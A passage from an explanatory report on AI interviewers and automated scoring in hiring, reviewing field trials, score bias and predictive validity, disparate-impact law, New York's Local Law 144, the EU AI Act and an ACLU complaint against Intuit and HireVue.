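The last row is easy to misread because the AI interviews got more people into jobs, but those people were no more likely to stay once they had started. In both groups, 82 percent of the people who started work were still there a month later (2,172 of 2,653 with the AI, 626 of 763 with a human). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary of the trial, reports a 6 percent retention advantage among people who started the job, but the paper gives that figure for people who accepted an offer, some of whom never started work. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers' productivity did not decline.

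The extra offers may have come from better information. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a requirement. But recruiters may also have been more lenient towards interviews they hadn't conducted, since they gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks than their own (2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90).

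They also gave those marks different weight depending on who had done the interview. Among applicants who came in person, an interview mark one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9.1-point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had done the interview, but only 4.4 points when the AI had. For the written English test, the figure was 10.8 points with a recruiter and 13.6 with the AI. Automating the interview seems to have shifted some weight to written English, and an audit of the interview alone would not reveal this. The shift is defensible here because the job consists of talking to customers in English, but for a warehouse job written English would be a proxy.

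The trial provides little evidence about differences between groups, because its main results combine all applicants, who were all applying for English-speaking work in one country. In a survey, 3.3 percent of people interviewed by the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a human. The difference is encouraging, but only 14 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and the higher figure represents about 20 people. The survey also measured how applicants felt they had been treated, not whether equally able men and women got equal offers.

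### Recorded interviews with an automated judge

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested an automated judge in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to one of three next steps. A control group only had to confirm that they were still interested, and 85 percent did. Another 94 applicants were invited to a live Zoom interview, and 68 percent took part. The rest were asked to record answers to five questions with no interviewer present, and 40 percent finished.

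Within the recorded group, the researchers randomly told some people that AI would assess them and others that the hiring team would. Those told AI would assess them were three percentage points less likely to finish, which could easily be chance, so the format was the main thing that put people off. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to finish, while race made no clear difference. An audit of scores would miss this because people who drop out have no score.

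The assessor was a commercial system with much the same design as HireVue's, and it scored the transcripts from 0 to 5. It uses RoBERTa, a small language model that employers can't prompt or give a new rubric. The system also checks which words appear in an answer, regardless of their order. Saying "team", for example, adds to the teamwork score, so the word is by design a proxy for teamwork.

Four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. In the table, "minority" means mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, and the gaps are in standard deviations.

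| Measure | Automated score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average minus men's | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Minority average minus everyone else's | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Men in the top quarter (59% of all interviewees) | 48% | 63% |
| Minority applicants in the top quarter (32% of all interviewees) | 37% | 30% |

The automated system's shortlist clearly differs from the recruiters', but the table doesn't show which is biased. The system had only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The recruiters may have been prejudiced against some voices and faces, or noticed something relevant that a transcript leaves out. Giving them only the transcripts would have shown how much of the difference came from the recordings and how much from who was judging.

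### Whether the scores predict anything

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts someone's later performance. It matters for every feature in the earlier audits because a paired test can show that hedging, for example, lowers a score, but not whether people who hedge do worse work.

Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80 percent of them. An automated score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role. For the recruiters' score, the figure was 3.9 points. With both scores in the same model, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9, although the difference between them was only weakly significant. The automated score explained only 2 percent of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' score only 0.6 percent.

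A new job is also a questionable measure of ability, because it mostly shows that another employer liked the applicant. If employers prefer polished speakers, a judge that rewards polish will predict who gets hired even if polish has nothing to do with the work. Similarly, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on AI in recruitment, that doing better on a company's past records doesn't show that a system improves hiring or job performance.

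Performance at work would be a better measure, but employers have it only for the people they hired. If a judge wrongly rejects hesitant speakers, their employer never finds out how good they would have been. One remedy is to hire a few people from just below the cut-off and see how they do. With data like that, an employer could estimate

performance = a + b × score + c × feature

where the feature is 1 for people who, say, hedge heavily and 0 for everyone else. If *c* is positive, heavy hedgers do better than their scores predict, so the judge is underrating them. Suppose *a* is 40, *b* is 10 and *c* is 5. A hedger who scored 3.0 would then perform at 40 + 30 + 5 = 75, the same as a plain speaker who scored 3.5, and the judge has been taking off half a point too much. If *c* is zero, the judge's treatment of hedging is about right on average, at least for the kind of performance being measured.

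Avery and colleagues found that the automated score predicted new jobs about equally well for men and women, and for minority applicants and others. This is reassuring about *b* but not about *c*, because a judge can rank people within each group equally well and still score one whole group too low.

Both trials compared whole hiring processes, which differed in the questions, the format, who dropped out and how recruiters used the results, so neither shows how much a proxy such as a hedge or a dialect feature hurts an applicant's chances. A process could also do better on average while treating a small group of applicants worse. Jabarian and Henkel may already have the data to look more closely, since they had transcripts for 34,109 applications and knew which applicants were hired and stayed. In the human-led interviews, applicants with a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences got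 more offers, and a next step would be to test whether they also turned out to be better employees.

### When applicants know a model is judging

There is some evidence against an assumption behind all of this, that people talk to a machine as they would to a person. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with over 13,000 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82), apparently because they believed an AI would value analysis more.

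A pilot on the freelancing site Upwork found a similar difference among 278 real applicants for an event-planning job, though the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. In another study, the effect was stronger among younger people. Age was the only one of many personal characteristics that significantly changed the effect, so that result may be a fluke.

If applicants play down intuition and feeling, a judge scoring empathy or teamwork could underrate them because they guessed wrong about what it rewards. These results are about how people described themselves, and the evidence on how they speak is less direct. According to Chicago Booth, applicants in the Philippines used fewer filler words and spoke more directly with the AI interviewer. But they knew that a human would judge them, so the change probably came from how the AI asked questions or simply from talking to a machine.

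The Monash trial is almost ideally designed to answer this question, because everyone had the same task of recording five answers, and people were told at random that either a person or a model would assess them. Comparing the two groups' transcripts would show whether people hedge less or talk longer for a model. Dropouts would complicate the comparison only slightly, since completion rates were similar in both groups. The answer is becoming more important because, as Goergen and colleagues point out, laws in the EU, Illinois and New York City now require employers to disclose assessment by a model.

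### Impact ratios in American law

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers unintentional discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex, religion or national origin, unless the employer shows that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A method's predictive validity is therefore relevant to whether it is lawful.

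The four-fifths rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which compare each group's pass rate with that of the most successful group. The Monash shortlists make a good worked example. Men were 58.8 percent of the interviewees, so if a quarter of all interviewees pass, the published shares imply these rates:

| Judge | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate / higher rate |
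|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 20.5% | 31.5% | 0.65 |
| Recruiters | 26.7% | 22.5% | 0.84 |

The recruiters' shortlist would satisfy the rule, while the automated one would raise a warning about its treatment of men. As in the Texas teaching audit, neither ratio proves or disproves bias, because the men and women gave different interviews. Under the guidelines, the rule is a rough guide, and statistical significance and small samples also matter.

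Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such cases low priority. The order didn't change Title VII, which still lets applicants sue employers themselves.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts any score above the median as a pass. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore publish good ratios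 for a cut-off it never uses. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

### Penalties that an impact ratio misses

Dialect and hedging are not categories in these audits, so a severe penalty can disappear into an average. In this invented example, everyone is equally able, and the judge fails most people who speak African American English:

| Applicants | Number | Pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
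| White | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Black, using standard English | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Black, using African American English | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All Black applicants | 500 | 215 | 43% |

The impact ratio by race is 43 / 50 = 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for dialect speakers is 15 / 50 = 0.30, which is below it.

A hedging penalty is even easier to miss, because men and women hedge almost equally often. Suppose 22 percent of women and 20 percent of men hedge heavily, and heavy hedgers pass 20 percent of the time instead of 50. Then 43.4 percent of women and 44.0 percent of men pass, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.99. A penalty on second-language speakers can also go unnoticed. Title VII protects national origin, but New York's audits don't report results by national origin, and many second-language speakers belong to the same racial categories as native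 speakers.

An employer rarely knows which applicants speak a dialect at home or learned English as an adult, so it usually can't calculate ratios for these groups itself. It can run a paired test without that information.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems more than their results. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide admission to education, or evaluate what students have learned. A model that scores essays can therefore fall under the same rules as one that judges interviews.

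Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, examine their training and test data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers and schools that use one have to assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants or students about it. The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or a paired test. A developer that examines its data only by race and sex could overlook dialect, as an auditor in New York could.

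The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and education. The current consolidated text gives the date now in force. Since February 2025, a separate ban has prohibited employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out scoring an applicant's enthusiasm from their tone of voice.

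### A complaint about an automated interview

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint in Colorado against the software company Intuit and its interview supplier, HireVue, on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning during her automated video interview, then rejected her and sent feedback advising her to practise active listening. The ACLU argues that automated speech systems work less well for deaf people and for speakers of some non-white dialects.

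Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it gives all applicants reasonable accommodations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment for this interview. If HireVue is right, no model scored her answers, and the dispute is about captions and human judgement. An applicant who gets only a rejection and a few lines of feedback cannot tell whether a model scored the interview.
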